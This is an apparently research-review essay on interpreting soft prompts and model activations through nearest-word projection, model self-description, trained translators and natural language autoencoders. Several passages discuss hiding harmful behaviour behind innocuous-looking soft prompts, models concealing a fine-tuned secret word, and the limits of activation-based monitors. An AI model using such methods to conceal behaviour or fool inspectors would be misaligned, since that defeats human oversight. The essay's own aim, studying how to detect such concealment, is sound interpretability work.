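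In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) turned three safety prompts, which are written instructions to be helpful and avoid harm, into trainable vectors for each of eight chat models with about seven billion parameters. They trained the vectors so that the model would refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Training did not penalise the vectors for moving away from the original text, but in 18 of the 24 cases their nearest words by distance were still exactly that text. In one of these cases, Orca-2 with its default safety prompt, training cut the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 22% to 1% on one benchmark without changing any of the projected words.

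In one of the other six cases, the projection reversed the instruction. The original told a Mistral model that its answers should not include harmful content. After training, the nearest words read "should have include any harmful", yet the model complied with only 1% of harmful requests on each of two benchmarks, slightly fewer than before. Most of the projections still described the general aim and only failed to show that the vectors now achieved it more effectively. Training also lasted only 160 steps, so the vectors had little time to move far from their starting points.

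In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjusted a request's embeddings when the response scored too high on OpenAI's moderation service, which rates text for harmful content. They moved the embeddings in a direction that lowered the score, and limited the angle to keep them close to the originals. They tested five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 2,000 adversarial requests. The number of flagged responses fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, it fell only from 278 to 59.

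In every case the adjusted vectors still projected to the original words. Random movement of the vectors doesn't explain the change, because a rival defence that adds noise to the embeddings left 199 of Llama's 218 responses flagged.

The same method failed when Saglam and Kalogerias tried to make responses more harmful. They think that safety training surrounds ordinary requests with a broad region where the model refuses, so small random probes change the moderation score too little to guide the search. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis that every region holds a good prompt for every task. But their search used only the model's responses, while Khashabi and colleagues used gradients computed through the model. A gradient-based search might still find vectors that project onto harmless words but produce harmful responses.

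## Where ordinary trained soft prompts lie relative to words

Training that doesn't steer a soft prompt towards a text often leaves its vectors far from any word, and where they end up depends heavily on where they started. The nearest words are then mostly gibberish, with an occasional clue to the task.

### Distance from the words

In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts and natural language occupy distinct regions of the same embedding space, so direct comparisons "may be misleading". They also warned that attackers could exploit unreadable prompts to manipulate a deployed model.

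The separation matters because nearest-word projection always returns a word, however far away it is. Suppose a model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each and point in random directions. Two such vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, but an unrelated vector's best match among 128,000 word embeddings would still reach about 0.07. In the output, that chance match looks the same as an exact one. Real embeddings share some common directions, so the chance level in a real model is probably somewhat higher.

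*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale, in two models with embeddings of this size. Each trained vector makes the model follow one instruction, such as answering in French. The nearest word to each language vector was the name of that language, with a similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. Another vector, which makes the model combine two instructions, had a similarity of only 0.09 to 0.10 to its nearest words, not much above chance. The language vectors started as the average embedding of a written instruction, while the combining vector started at zero, and its training also pushed it away from the other vectors.

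### Gibberish with clues in it

Patel and colleagues trained soft prompts for a small version of T5 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. One projection into words begins "summarize moale Whole yes yes asfalt spalat". "Moale", "asfalt" and "spalat" are Romanian for "soft", "asphalt" and "washed", and they appear because T5's training included translation into Romanian.

Patel and colleagues measured how unnatural such text is by computing its perplexity with GPT2-XL. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Projections of 100-token prompts scored 6.1, compared with 2.8 for natural text. These figures are probably logarithms of perplexity, because ordinary English rarely has a perplexity as low as 2.8 under GPT-2. If so, the average projected token was about 27 times less probable than a token of natural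 text.

The word "yes" recurs in all five of the printed 100-token projections, and it may be the most informative part. On BoolQ, the best soft prompts reached 62% accuracy, compared with 38% for no prompt. About 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so a model would get 62% by always answering yes and 38% by always answering no. The soft prompt may have done little more than switch the model's default answer from no to yes. In that case the projection contained the essential word, but a reader would have had no reason to pick it over other words in the projection, such as "asphalt".

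Patel and colleagues offer two reasons for the gibberish. First, token embeddings are so sparse in a space of this size that a trained vector is likely to be far from all of them, so projecting it onto one discards a lot. Second, the model received only token embeddings as input during training, so it may behave erratically on vectors that lie between them.

They say the performance gain disappears when the projected words replace the vectors, but they give no figures. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* does give figures, for a model that finds objects in images. The model's average score over nine datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 8.9 without a soft prompt, 13.1 with one, and 9.9 with each trained vector replaced by its nearest word. The words therefore kept about a quarter of the improvement, although the paper describes them as keeping most of it. Even on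 the six datasets where the words helped, they kept only a third.

### Training for readability

If legibility is a by-product of training, the obvious remedy is to train for it. Patel and colleagues proposed to minimise

J(P) = task loss(P) + λ · perplexity(nearest words of P),

where λ sets how much readability counts. This is different from steering a prompt towards a chosen text, because any natural-sounding text will do.

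The difficulty is that the nearest word stays the same while the vector moves within a region, so it provides no useful gradient. Patel and colleagues planned to get around this with an existing method called PEZ:

1. Keep a set of free vectors, and find the nearest token to each.
2. Run the model on those tokens' embeddings, and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the free vectors, and repeat. A word changes when its vector crosses into another token's region.

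PEZ's finished prompt consists of words, so there is no gap between its vectors and their projection. But even without the perplexity term, PEZ reached only 38% on BoolQ, the same as with no prompt, so Patel and colleagues never added the term to it.

They switched to RLPrompt, in which a language model with a small trainable layer proposes word prompts and is rewarded for their accuracy. They added a perplexity penalty to the reward and searched for prompts that would make DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, classify film reviews.

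| Words in prompt | Weight on perplexity | Accuracy | Prompt found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 | 0.01 | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 5 | Perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |
| 15 | None | 78% | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 | 0.01 | 69% | Site Site Site Manager Manager … |
| 15 | Perplexity only | 50% | Options Info Info Info Info … |

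The small penalty lowered accuracy by about ten points, and training on perplexity alone reduced it to the level of guessing. These results show a trade-off between accuracy and predictability, but they don't establish the fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance that Patel and colleagues claim. "Manager Manager Manager" has a low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict, but it isn't a readable instruction. Patel and colleagues concede that perplexity may be a poor stand-in for readability.

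The penalty worked a little better when the task was to rewrite reviews in a different style. Rewriting quality fell by about 10%, and real words such as "description" replaced fragments such as "Ggrated", though the words still didn't form a phrase.

All the prompts in these comparisons are also made of words, so we can infer little from the results about whether a soft prompt, which is far less constrained, would have to lose accuracy to become readable. The steered prompts, at least, projected to fluent text with almost no loss of accuracy.

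### The influence of the starting point

Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space separate from words, while Lester and colleagues found related words, and often the answer labels, near their trained vectors. Both findings can be right because training setups differ.

Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, trained prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B, mostly on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They varied the distribution from which they randomly drew the starting vectors, testing several such distributions, which they call priors. One was concentrated near zero. Another was a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the model's token embeddings. A third avoided the dense region where most of the embeddings lie.

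The trained vectors tended to stay in the region where they started. Those that started in a narrow cloud remained in it, while many of those drawn from a broad distribution stayed far from the embeddings of ordinary text and kept some of their original spread. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affected how far the vectors ended up from the word embeddings. All the prompts reached the same final quality, but those that started farther away took longer.

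Sedov and colleagues also trained vectors that enter the model at its last three layers. Those initialized from a broad distribution ended up entirely outside the range of activations that ordinary text produces. They worked as well as the others, so the model could evidently use vectors from regions that never came up in its training.

The evidence comes from one small model, and Sedov and colleagues say the quality was equal but give no scores. They judged position mainly from two-dimensional plots of a space with 2,048 dimensions. Their projection method can only shrink distances, so vectors that look far apart are far apart, but vectors that look close may not be. In one plot, a few of the trained vectors ended up near ordinary text, and these might account for most of the prompt's effect. Sedov and colleagues think they don't, because earlier work found that very short prompts perform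 poorly. Deleting the distant vectors and measuring the accuracy again would test this more directly.

One reason vectors stay near their starting points is that gradient descent moves them only in directions that change the loss, and stops once the loss is low. Everything else in the starting vector remains. In Hsu and Lai's one-layer network, for example, training would leave the free dimensions unchanged, and they could still determine which word is nearest. Many practical optimisers rescale the step for each number separately, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

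The position of a trained vector therefore depends partly on its starting point, learning rate and training time. For example, the object-detection prompt vectors in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* started as the embedding of a single space. After training, their nearest words were still close to that embedding, even though the vectors now improved detection.

Anyone who has the training data could partly correct for this by training the same prompt from several starting points. Words that appear after only one of them probably reflect that starting point. Someone who receives only the finished soft prompt can't run this check.

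### A different list to compare with

The comparisons so far all use the embedding matrix, which may be the wrong set of vectors to compare against. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so "bank" has one embedding for both its river and money senses. As the layers process a sentence, the vector at each position comes to reflect the surrounding words. A trained vector might resemble one of these contextual vectors without resembling any entry in the embedding matrix.

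The object-detection study gives a small example of how much the list can matter. In one experiment, the researchers removed the object's name from the request, so the soft prompt had to supply it. The nearest words were still close to the space character, but the nearest image patches showed the object. When the request named the object, the nearest patches didn't match it, presumably because the soft prompt didn't need to identify it.

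Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, tested contextual vectors on a much larger scale. They studied language models that accept images. In nine of their 15 models, a small network called a connector turns each patch of a picture into an input vector for a frozen language model. The researchers trained only the connector, to make the language model produce the right caption. As in prompt tuning, the objective didn't reward vectors for being close to words. Their method works like this:

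1. Run about three million short image descriptions through the language model, and store the vectors it computes for the words at eight of its layers, with up to 20 examples per vocabulary token.
2. Take the vector for an image patch, at the input or at any later layer, and compute its cosine similarity to all the stored vectors.
3. Report the closest ones, along with the descriptions they came from.

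For example, a patch of a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged the five closest words for each patch and counted the patch's vector as interpretable if at least one word related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the picture. The table shows averages over all 15 models and the layers tested.

| Compared with | Share judged interpretable |
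|---|---|
| Input embeddings (nearest-word projection) | 32% |
| The output matrix, which the model uses to choose its next word | 24% |
| Words in context (LatentLens) | 68% |

This standard is lenient, and a list drawn from image descriptions is more likely to produce matches when the subject is images. Two checks make the result more convincing. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. Krojer and colleagues also tested a connector after only 100 training steps and found that the share of vectors judged interpretable was about 12%, compared with 71% at the end of training. This shows that the list and the judge don't make every vector look interpretable.

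The comparison also suggests why nearest-word projection does badly. Even before the first layer, the image vectors were most similar to contextual vectors from the middle of the model, often from layer 8 or 16. But projection compares them with word embeddings, which the model has not yet processed.

Nearest-word projection still made 34 to 62% of the vectors interpretable for models built on the language model OLMo, but less than 20% for those built on Qwen2. In early trials with OLMo, Krojer and colleagues found many sensible nearest words at similarities of only 0.07 to 0.15. A low similarity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant.

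With a contextual list, interpretability fell sharply at some layers in three of the six ready-made models. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced this to a few stored vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture showed. Putting each dimension on a common scale removed the effect and brought interpretability in these models to roughly 50 to 80% at every layer.

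LatentLens has passed a test of whether its words fit the picture, but Krojer and colleagues haven't shown that those words describe what the model uses. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable vectors to see which mattered more for captions, but considered the results too preliminary to publish.

### Whether this would work for soft prompts

Nobody appears to have tried LatentLens on tuned soft prompts or on compression tokens. Krojer and colleagues name soft prompts as a possible extension, but the follow-up work they describe is on audio, video and the vectors that some models use to reason without words.

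One of their experiments suggests that soft prompts would be harder to read than images. They trained a connector to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, instead of writing captions. The share of interpretable vectors fell from 72% to 38%, and those that remained matched generic words such as "upper" and "background". A soft prompt for sorting film reviews also has to produce just one of two labels, so training may do as little to make it resemble descriptive language.

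A soft prompt may also have no contextual match. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts can change a network's activations in ways that no sequence of real tokens can, and that they work even on untrained networks. If a soft prompt puts a language model into a state that no text produces, no list of vectors computed from text will contain that state. The problem would then lie in the soft prompt itself, which would need to be trained differently. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, for example, places the prompt inside an ordinary sentence during training to keep the activations close to those of natural language.

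Compression tokens may be better candidates, because many compressors learn to reproduce text, which is closer to writing captions than to choosing a label. The nearest thing to a test is *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), which replaces a prompt with one vector and compares that vector with the model's activations for the words of the original prompt. The vector was closest to the words that carried most of the meaning. But it is a weighted sum of those activations, with the largest weights on the same words, so much of the similarity follows from how it is constructed. The memory slots of Ge and colleagues are a harder case, because their compressor can store the text in any form the decoder can use.

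## Asking a language model to describe a soft prompt

A language model asked to describe a soft prompt for a simple classification task often names the task and its labels correctly. There is much less evidence that such descriptions would reveal a behaviour nobody was looking for.

### Copying the prompt's activations into a question

Ramati and colleagues call their method InSPEcT. It uses a general technique named Patchscopes, which copies a model's internal activations from one run into another. For a film-review prompt of 14 vectors, it works like this:

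1. Run the model on the soft prompt and store the activations at its 14 positions, at one chosen layer.
2. Write a second prompt in ordinary words. It lists a few other classification tasks, each with a description and its labels, and ends with 14 placeholder tokens.
3. Run the model on the second prompt. At another chosen layer, overwrite the activations at the placeholders with the stored ones.
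4. Let the model continue writing.

If the stored activations represent a task, the model should follow the pattern of the examples and describe that task. Activations stored from a later layer reflect how the model has processed the soft prompt's vectors, which nearest-word projection does not capture.

Ramati and colleagues used the five tasks from the waywardness experiments and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each task they trained 12 prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training. They had the model describe each copy three times, with different example tasks in the second prompt each time. They then scored each description by its class rate, the share of the task's labels that appeared in it, and by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a set of reference descriptions.

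The best descriptions contained every label and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. One description of a film-review prompt was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

However, the class rate doesn't penalise extra labels. Ramati and colleagues count one news description as accurate even though it lists politics, which isn't a label in that task. Sentiment classification is also so common that a model might name it by default.

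The model's descriptions improved as the soft prompts became more accurate during training, even though the second prompt stayed the same. This is evidence against a default guess, which would have scored about as well from the start. Ramati and colleagues conclude that the model can interpret soft prompts better when they are more effective. But accuracy and readability might both rise because the vectors have had more training, and no experiment varied one while holding the other fixed.

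Longer prompts were also easier to describe, perhaps because each vector has to carry fewer features of the task.

Ramati and colleagues published results for only four of the five tasks. They omitted TREC, the question-sorting task, because both accuracy and readability were low. The failure fits the trend, but leaving it out makes the method look more reliable than it was.

### A test for learned shortcuts

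Someone inspecting a soft prompt often already knows the task and wants to know how the prompt does it. To test whether descriptions could help, Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A well-known flaw in SNLI is that some words give away the answer. Negations, for example, are especially common in contradictions, so a model can often get the right label without comparing the sentences.

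This time the researchers used the second prompt to ask the model which features it uses for each label. They counted how often the answers contained any of the five words most closely tied to each label in the dataset. Those words became more common early in training, while two comparison groups, frequent words and random words from the model's answers, became slightly less common.

They then checked whether the words matched the model's behaviour. Suppose the second sentence follows from the first in 65% of the pairs containing "outside", and the model labels 70% of those pairs that way. Its bias for "outside" is then 5 percentage points. When a description contained a biased word, the model was usually biased in the expected direction, and when it didn't, the average bias was about zero. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 3 in 100 billion, according to a sign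 test.

This is the best evidence that a description can reveal something about how a soft prompt works. But the researchers already knew which words to count, and a reader who saw "outside" in an answer would have no particular reason to suspect a shortcut. The comparison words came from the model's own answers, so the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that any word typical of SNLI would have become more common. The sign test also treats many measurements from the same ten prompts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

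### The choice of layers

InSPEcT requires no training, but someone has to choose the layer to copy from and the layer to copy to. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most of them produce nonsense. For each task, they tried all 1,024 and kept the pair whose descriptions best matched the known answers, which took about 25 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

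A person inspecting an unknown prompt has no answer to compare the attempts with. The search also makes the method look better than it typically performs, because it uses the answer to pick the best of 1,024 attempts.

A fairer test is to choose the layers on one set of tasks and then describe prompts for others. Kongsomjit and colleagues did this with a large collection of new classification tasks, each with five labels. Copying activations from layer 27 back to layer 0 worked best on the first set, but on the test tasks the descriptions scored zero for both the share of correct labels and overall accuracy. One prompt sorted sentences into drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, but InSPEcT described it as "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe".

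These prompts averaged only 74% accuracy, which might explain part of the failure but can't explain all of it. A model trained to describe soft prompts described the same ones fairly well.

### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Training it required many soft prompts, each 20 vectors long and paired with a matching text, so the researchers built two collections of these pairs.

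For the first collection, another language model generated 5,500 sets of five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software, and wrote 100 sentences for each label. For each set, the researchers trained a soft prompt to sort the sentences by label and paired that prompt with the list of labels. The labels in a set had to be closely related, because the translator generalised less well when they weren't.

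The second collection contained 635 tasks from an existing dataset and covered a wider range of work, including summarising, writing questions and translating. The text for each prompt was the task's written instruction. With so few examples, the translator tended to memorise them, so the researchers added ten paraphrases of each instruction. This raised the score its descriptions achieved as prompts from 0.12 to 0.18.

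On classification tasks that the translator hadn't seen in training, its descriptions contained 80% of the correct labels. The F1 score, which also penalises wrong labels, was 0.68. For the five musical instruments, it named them all but added harp, cello and banjo. For five types of medicine, it named four and wrote "antiseptic" instead of "antipyretic". These answers suggest that the translator partly recovers the theme and then lists likely members of it. That strategy can score well because the labels in each set are closely related.

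Kongsomjit and colleagues also compared the translator with InSPEcT on new soft prompts for the five original tasks.

| Task | Labels found by translator | Labels found by InSPEcT | Translator F1 | InSPEcT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 100% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| AGNews | 100% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 83% | 16% | 0.62 | 0.18 |

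The TREC prompts evidently contained label information that InSPEcT missed. So when a method fails to describe a soft prompt, the method may be at fault, not the prompt.

The wider range of tasks was harder. The translator's descriptions had a word overlap of 0.24 with the true instructions, compared with 0.14 for InSPEcT. Their similarity in meaning, measured by cosine similarity, was 0.43, compared with 0.27 for InSPEcT. Some descriptions were nearly right but included invented details. One task was to judge whether one sentence could plausibly be the result of another. The translator got the two answer labels right, but wrote that the sentences explained a "plot hole or inconsistency".

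Other descriptions were completely wrong. For SST-5, where the task is to grade film reviews, the general translator described labelling messages as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO". InSPEcT's failures are often visibly garbled, so a reader can suspect an error, but this description is as fluent and specific as a correct one.

### Using the descriptions as prompts

The translator's descriptions kept 32% of soft-prompt performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's. But the 32% is for the best of ten descriptions of each prompt, which the researchers chose by testing all ten on labelled examples. A person with only the soft prompt couldn't pick the best one this way.

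Comparing the descriptions with an uninformative prompt is more useful here. Kongsomjit and colleagues wrote one that only tells the model to predict the output for a given input. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as this prompt, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's, so most of the translator's descriptions probably contained some information about the task. A quarter of them did at least as well as the original instructions.

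The descriptions also worked on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that had no part in training the translator. All the fluent prompts did better there than on Llama, while InSPEcT's did worse than the uninformative prompt. This suggests that the translator's descriptions work because of what they mean, since strings that exploit one model's quirks usually fail on another.

### Behaviours outside the official task

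Neither InSPEcT nor the translator has passed a test like the résumé prompt, where a seller hides discrimination behind an innocent description. The translator learned only to state the official task, so it would most likely write that the prompt ranks résumés, which is true but omits the discrimination the buyer needs to know about.

InSPEcT doesn't train on official descriptions, but its examples encourage the model to answer with a task and a list of labels, which gives it no place to state a hidden rule. The model could state one in response to the SNLI experiment's question about features, but other researchers had already documented the shortcuts in that experiment.

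Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest extending the translator by training it on tasks built from smaller steps, such as counting how often a certain negative word appears. It could then learn to list the steps that a soft prompt uses. It would probably still do poorly on steps unlike any in its training data, which are the steps an inspector would most want to find.

### Training the prompt to fit into a sentence

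Both methods start with an already trained soft prompt. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), Maher instead changed how the prompt was trained, so that the model could describe it when asked directly.

The experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, and soft prompts of four vectors. Maher first gave the model a written instruction, "Be concise", and recorded the probabilities it assigned to each next token. The soft prompt then had to make the model produce the same probabilities without the instruction. Maher measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and scored the soft prompt by how much of that difference it removed. Because Maher knew the instruction, the descriptions could be checked against it.

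An ordinary soft prompt, placed before the user's message, removed 97% of the difference. Its nearest words were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean. Their similarities to the prompt were about 0.09, roughly what a random vector would reach in this model. When Maher asked the model what the prompt meant, one answer mentioned being concise, but others were unhelpful, such as "Rewrite."

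A prompt for answering in Spanish failed in a different way. The model described it in Spanish, because the prompt affected every answer, including answers about the prompt. This is a general difficulty with asking a model about something that is currently changing its behaviour. For instance, a prompt that makes a model lie might also make it lie about the prompt.

Maher then trained new prompts inside short sentence frames, such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___.", and switched between frames during training so that the prompt wouldn't depend on any one frame. The framed version of the conciseness prompt removed 99% of the difference, and the model described it as "Be concise." It described the Spanish prompt as "Please respond in Spanish", this time in English.

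Maher suggests that the frame puts the vectors where the content of a command would normally go, so the model treats them as a concept it can describe. To test this, Maher used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. The table compares the layer 17 features that the soft prompts activated with those that the original instruction or steering activated. The "Persona" row is for a third prompt, which imitates a literary character.

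| Target | Difference removed, ordinary prompt | Difference removed, framed prompt | Features active for the target | Shared by ordinary prompt | Shared by framed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 97% | 99% | 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Spanish | – | – | 210 | 10 | 27 |
| Persona | 76% | 66% | 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The framed conciseness prompt activated features for brevity and short answers, and the framed Spanish prompt activated features for Spanish. The ordinary conciseness prompt mostly activated features that respond to noise and anomalies. But the framed prompts shared only 7% of the conciseness instruction's features and 13% of the Spanish instruction's, so Maher's statement that they break down into "the same features" as the instruction is too strong.

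The autoencoder also had trouble representing the ordinary conciseness prompt. Its error at layer 17 was about 50 times higher than for random tokens, which suggests that the prompt had put the model into a state that text rarely produces. But the ordinary Spanish prompt was much closer to normal, and the model still couldn't describe it cleanly, so unusual activations can't be the whole reason that ordinary prompts are hard to describe.

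### A persona with invented names

For the third prompt, Maher chose a behaviour that didn't come from a written instruction. Earlier research had found a direction in the model's activations that runs from the usual helpful assistant to increasingly theatrical characters. Adding a vector along this direction made Gemma respond in brooding literary prose when asked to describe a perfect morning. Maher trained soft prompts to imitate the result.

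Here the framed prompt removed less of the difference than the ordinary one, 66% compared with 76%. When Maher asked about the framed prompt, the model's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator". Others included instructions to be "like a Bijagalese windjammer" or to speak for someone named "Iaeb Jagthos", neither of which exists. A shorter summary of the work, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, reports that the descriptions also named William S. Burroughs.

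The invented names may reflect something real about the prompt. A feature that responds to proper nouns rose from the 15th strongest in the ordinary prompt to the 4th strongest in the framed one, so the model may have been treating the vectors as the name of a character. The frames probably encouraged this, because "Be ___" and "Act ___" are naturally followed by a character. Still, a reader can learn little about what the prompt does from a name like "Iaeb Jagthos".

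The overlap in features is also weaker evidence here than it appears in the table. The ordinary prompt activated only 21 features, all of which the steered model also activated. The framed prompt activated 92, and the steered model also activated 73 of them. The framed prompt therefore shared more features mainly because it activated more. Neither prompt activated the steered model's strongest features, which describe tone.

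Maher reports detailed results for only these three targets, all on one small model. The shorter summary mentions a fourth target, giving wrong answers. Two of the three are behaviours you can describe completely in a couple of everyday words, so they don't show whether framing would help with a complicated task.

The method also depends on the cooperation of whoever trains the prompt. A company could use frames to keep its own prompts readable, or refuse to accept prompts trained without them. But a dishonest seller could train a prompt with frames while also rewarding the model for describing it falsely, much as Khashabi and colleagues rewarded false nearest words. Maher didn't test whether this would work.

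### Learning a new word

Maher adapted the questions from a method that adds a word to the model's vocabulary. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained one new embedding at a time for the same Gemma model and left all other weights unchanged. Each training example used the new word in a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", followed by a response with the desired property, such as being one sentence long. Training made that response more likely and the model's usual one less likely. The model could then describe many of the new words, although it had never seen a definition.

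To check a description, Hewitt and colleagues put it in place of the new word and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

score = (result − usual behaviour) / (training examples − usual behaviour).

A score of 0% means no change, and 100% means the answers matched the training examples. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the examples. The table gives scores for the new words themselves, longer descriptions the model wrote in answer to a set of questions, and the best single-word synonym it suggested.

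| Property | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the vectors. This is much better than the translator's 32%, but the tasks were far easier. Most of these properties have a common name, and the model could already produce them on request. The description did worst for the frequent use of "like", a wording habit that the model might not identify as the point of the examples.

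A high score doesn't guarantee a true description. The new word for wrong answers was trained on deliberately incorrect responses, but one of the model's descriptions of it mentioned truncated sentences, missing words and "a random assortment of characters". Such instructions would certainly produce bad answers, but not the kind in the training examples. This may be why descriptions scored 127% here, more than the new word itself.

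Hewitt and colleagues also found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that have the intended effect on a model for no reason a person would recognise. When they asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

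The example of "lack" weakens the argument that a description must be meaningful if it works on a second model. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google and may have learned from similar data, so success on another company's model is somewhat better evidence. But only testing a description on people can show for certain whether they understand it.

Hewitt and colleagues trained their new words inside sentences, and Maher thinks this is why the model could describe them. This is plausible, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't train a version without the sentence for comparison. They also noticed that the trained embeddings could be unusually long, which would put them far from ordinary words. If so, the model can describe a vector that isn't close to any word.

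### Checking a description without knowing the answer

Each of these studies relied on a known answer at some point, either to choose layers, to train a translator or to judge the result. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation it describes. They work on a single activation h, taken from a middle or late layer, as follows:

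1. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description.
2. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

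The score is the share of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the score the autoencoders reached after reinforcement learning.

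Unlike InSPEcT and the translator, these autoencoders have helped researchers find something unexpected. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in another language. The training data confirmed the fault, so the finding doesn't rest on the descriptions alone.

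Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect what the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse instead, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the model changed its rhyme as intended, though some of the new lines were odd.

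### How far to trust the autoencoders

Denamganaï's proof that a good reconstruction score can't guarantee a truthful description has some experimental support. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers in the MATS training programme tested what happens when the verbaliser starts out badly. Some of their verbalisers began by making plausible guesses about the text behind an activation, and others by making implausible ones, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs.

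During training, the share of plausible descriptions rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% for the verbalisers that started out implausible, and fell from 21% to 7.6% for those that started out plausible. If reconstruction favoured true descriptions, training should have corrected the implausible verbalisers. The researchers say their results cast doubt on the method if they hold at larger scale. They may not hold, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied.

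*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an autoencoder still works when the model behaves in ways not covered by the autoencoder's training. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then applied the original models' autoencoders with no further training.

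The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions in a conversation. The verbaliser couldn't have copied the word from the user's messages, because none contained it. At positions where all three versions of a model read the same text, the descriptions named that version's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. So the descriptions captured something that fine-tuning had added and the model was concealing. However, the judge knew which word to look for, and Torrielli and colleagues count success by position. An inspector who didn't know the word would still have to pick it out of many other descriptions.

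According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic is investing in methods that read activations because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Their written reasoning may therefore become a less useful warning of bad behaviour. Anthropic now runs monitors in production built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

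### Whether this would work on soft prompts

These studies apply natural language autoencoders to activations from ordinary text and from fine-tuned models, but none reports a test on soft prompts. Such a test would be fairly simple for a model that already has an autoencoder. An experimenter could run the model on a soft prompt followed by a film review, then use the autoencoder to describe the activations at the soft prompt's positions and at the words of the review.

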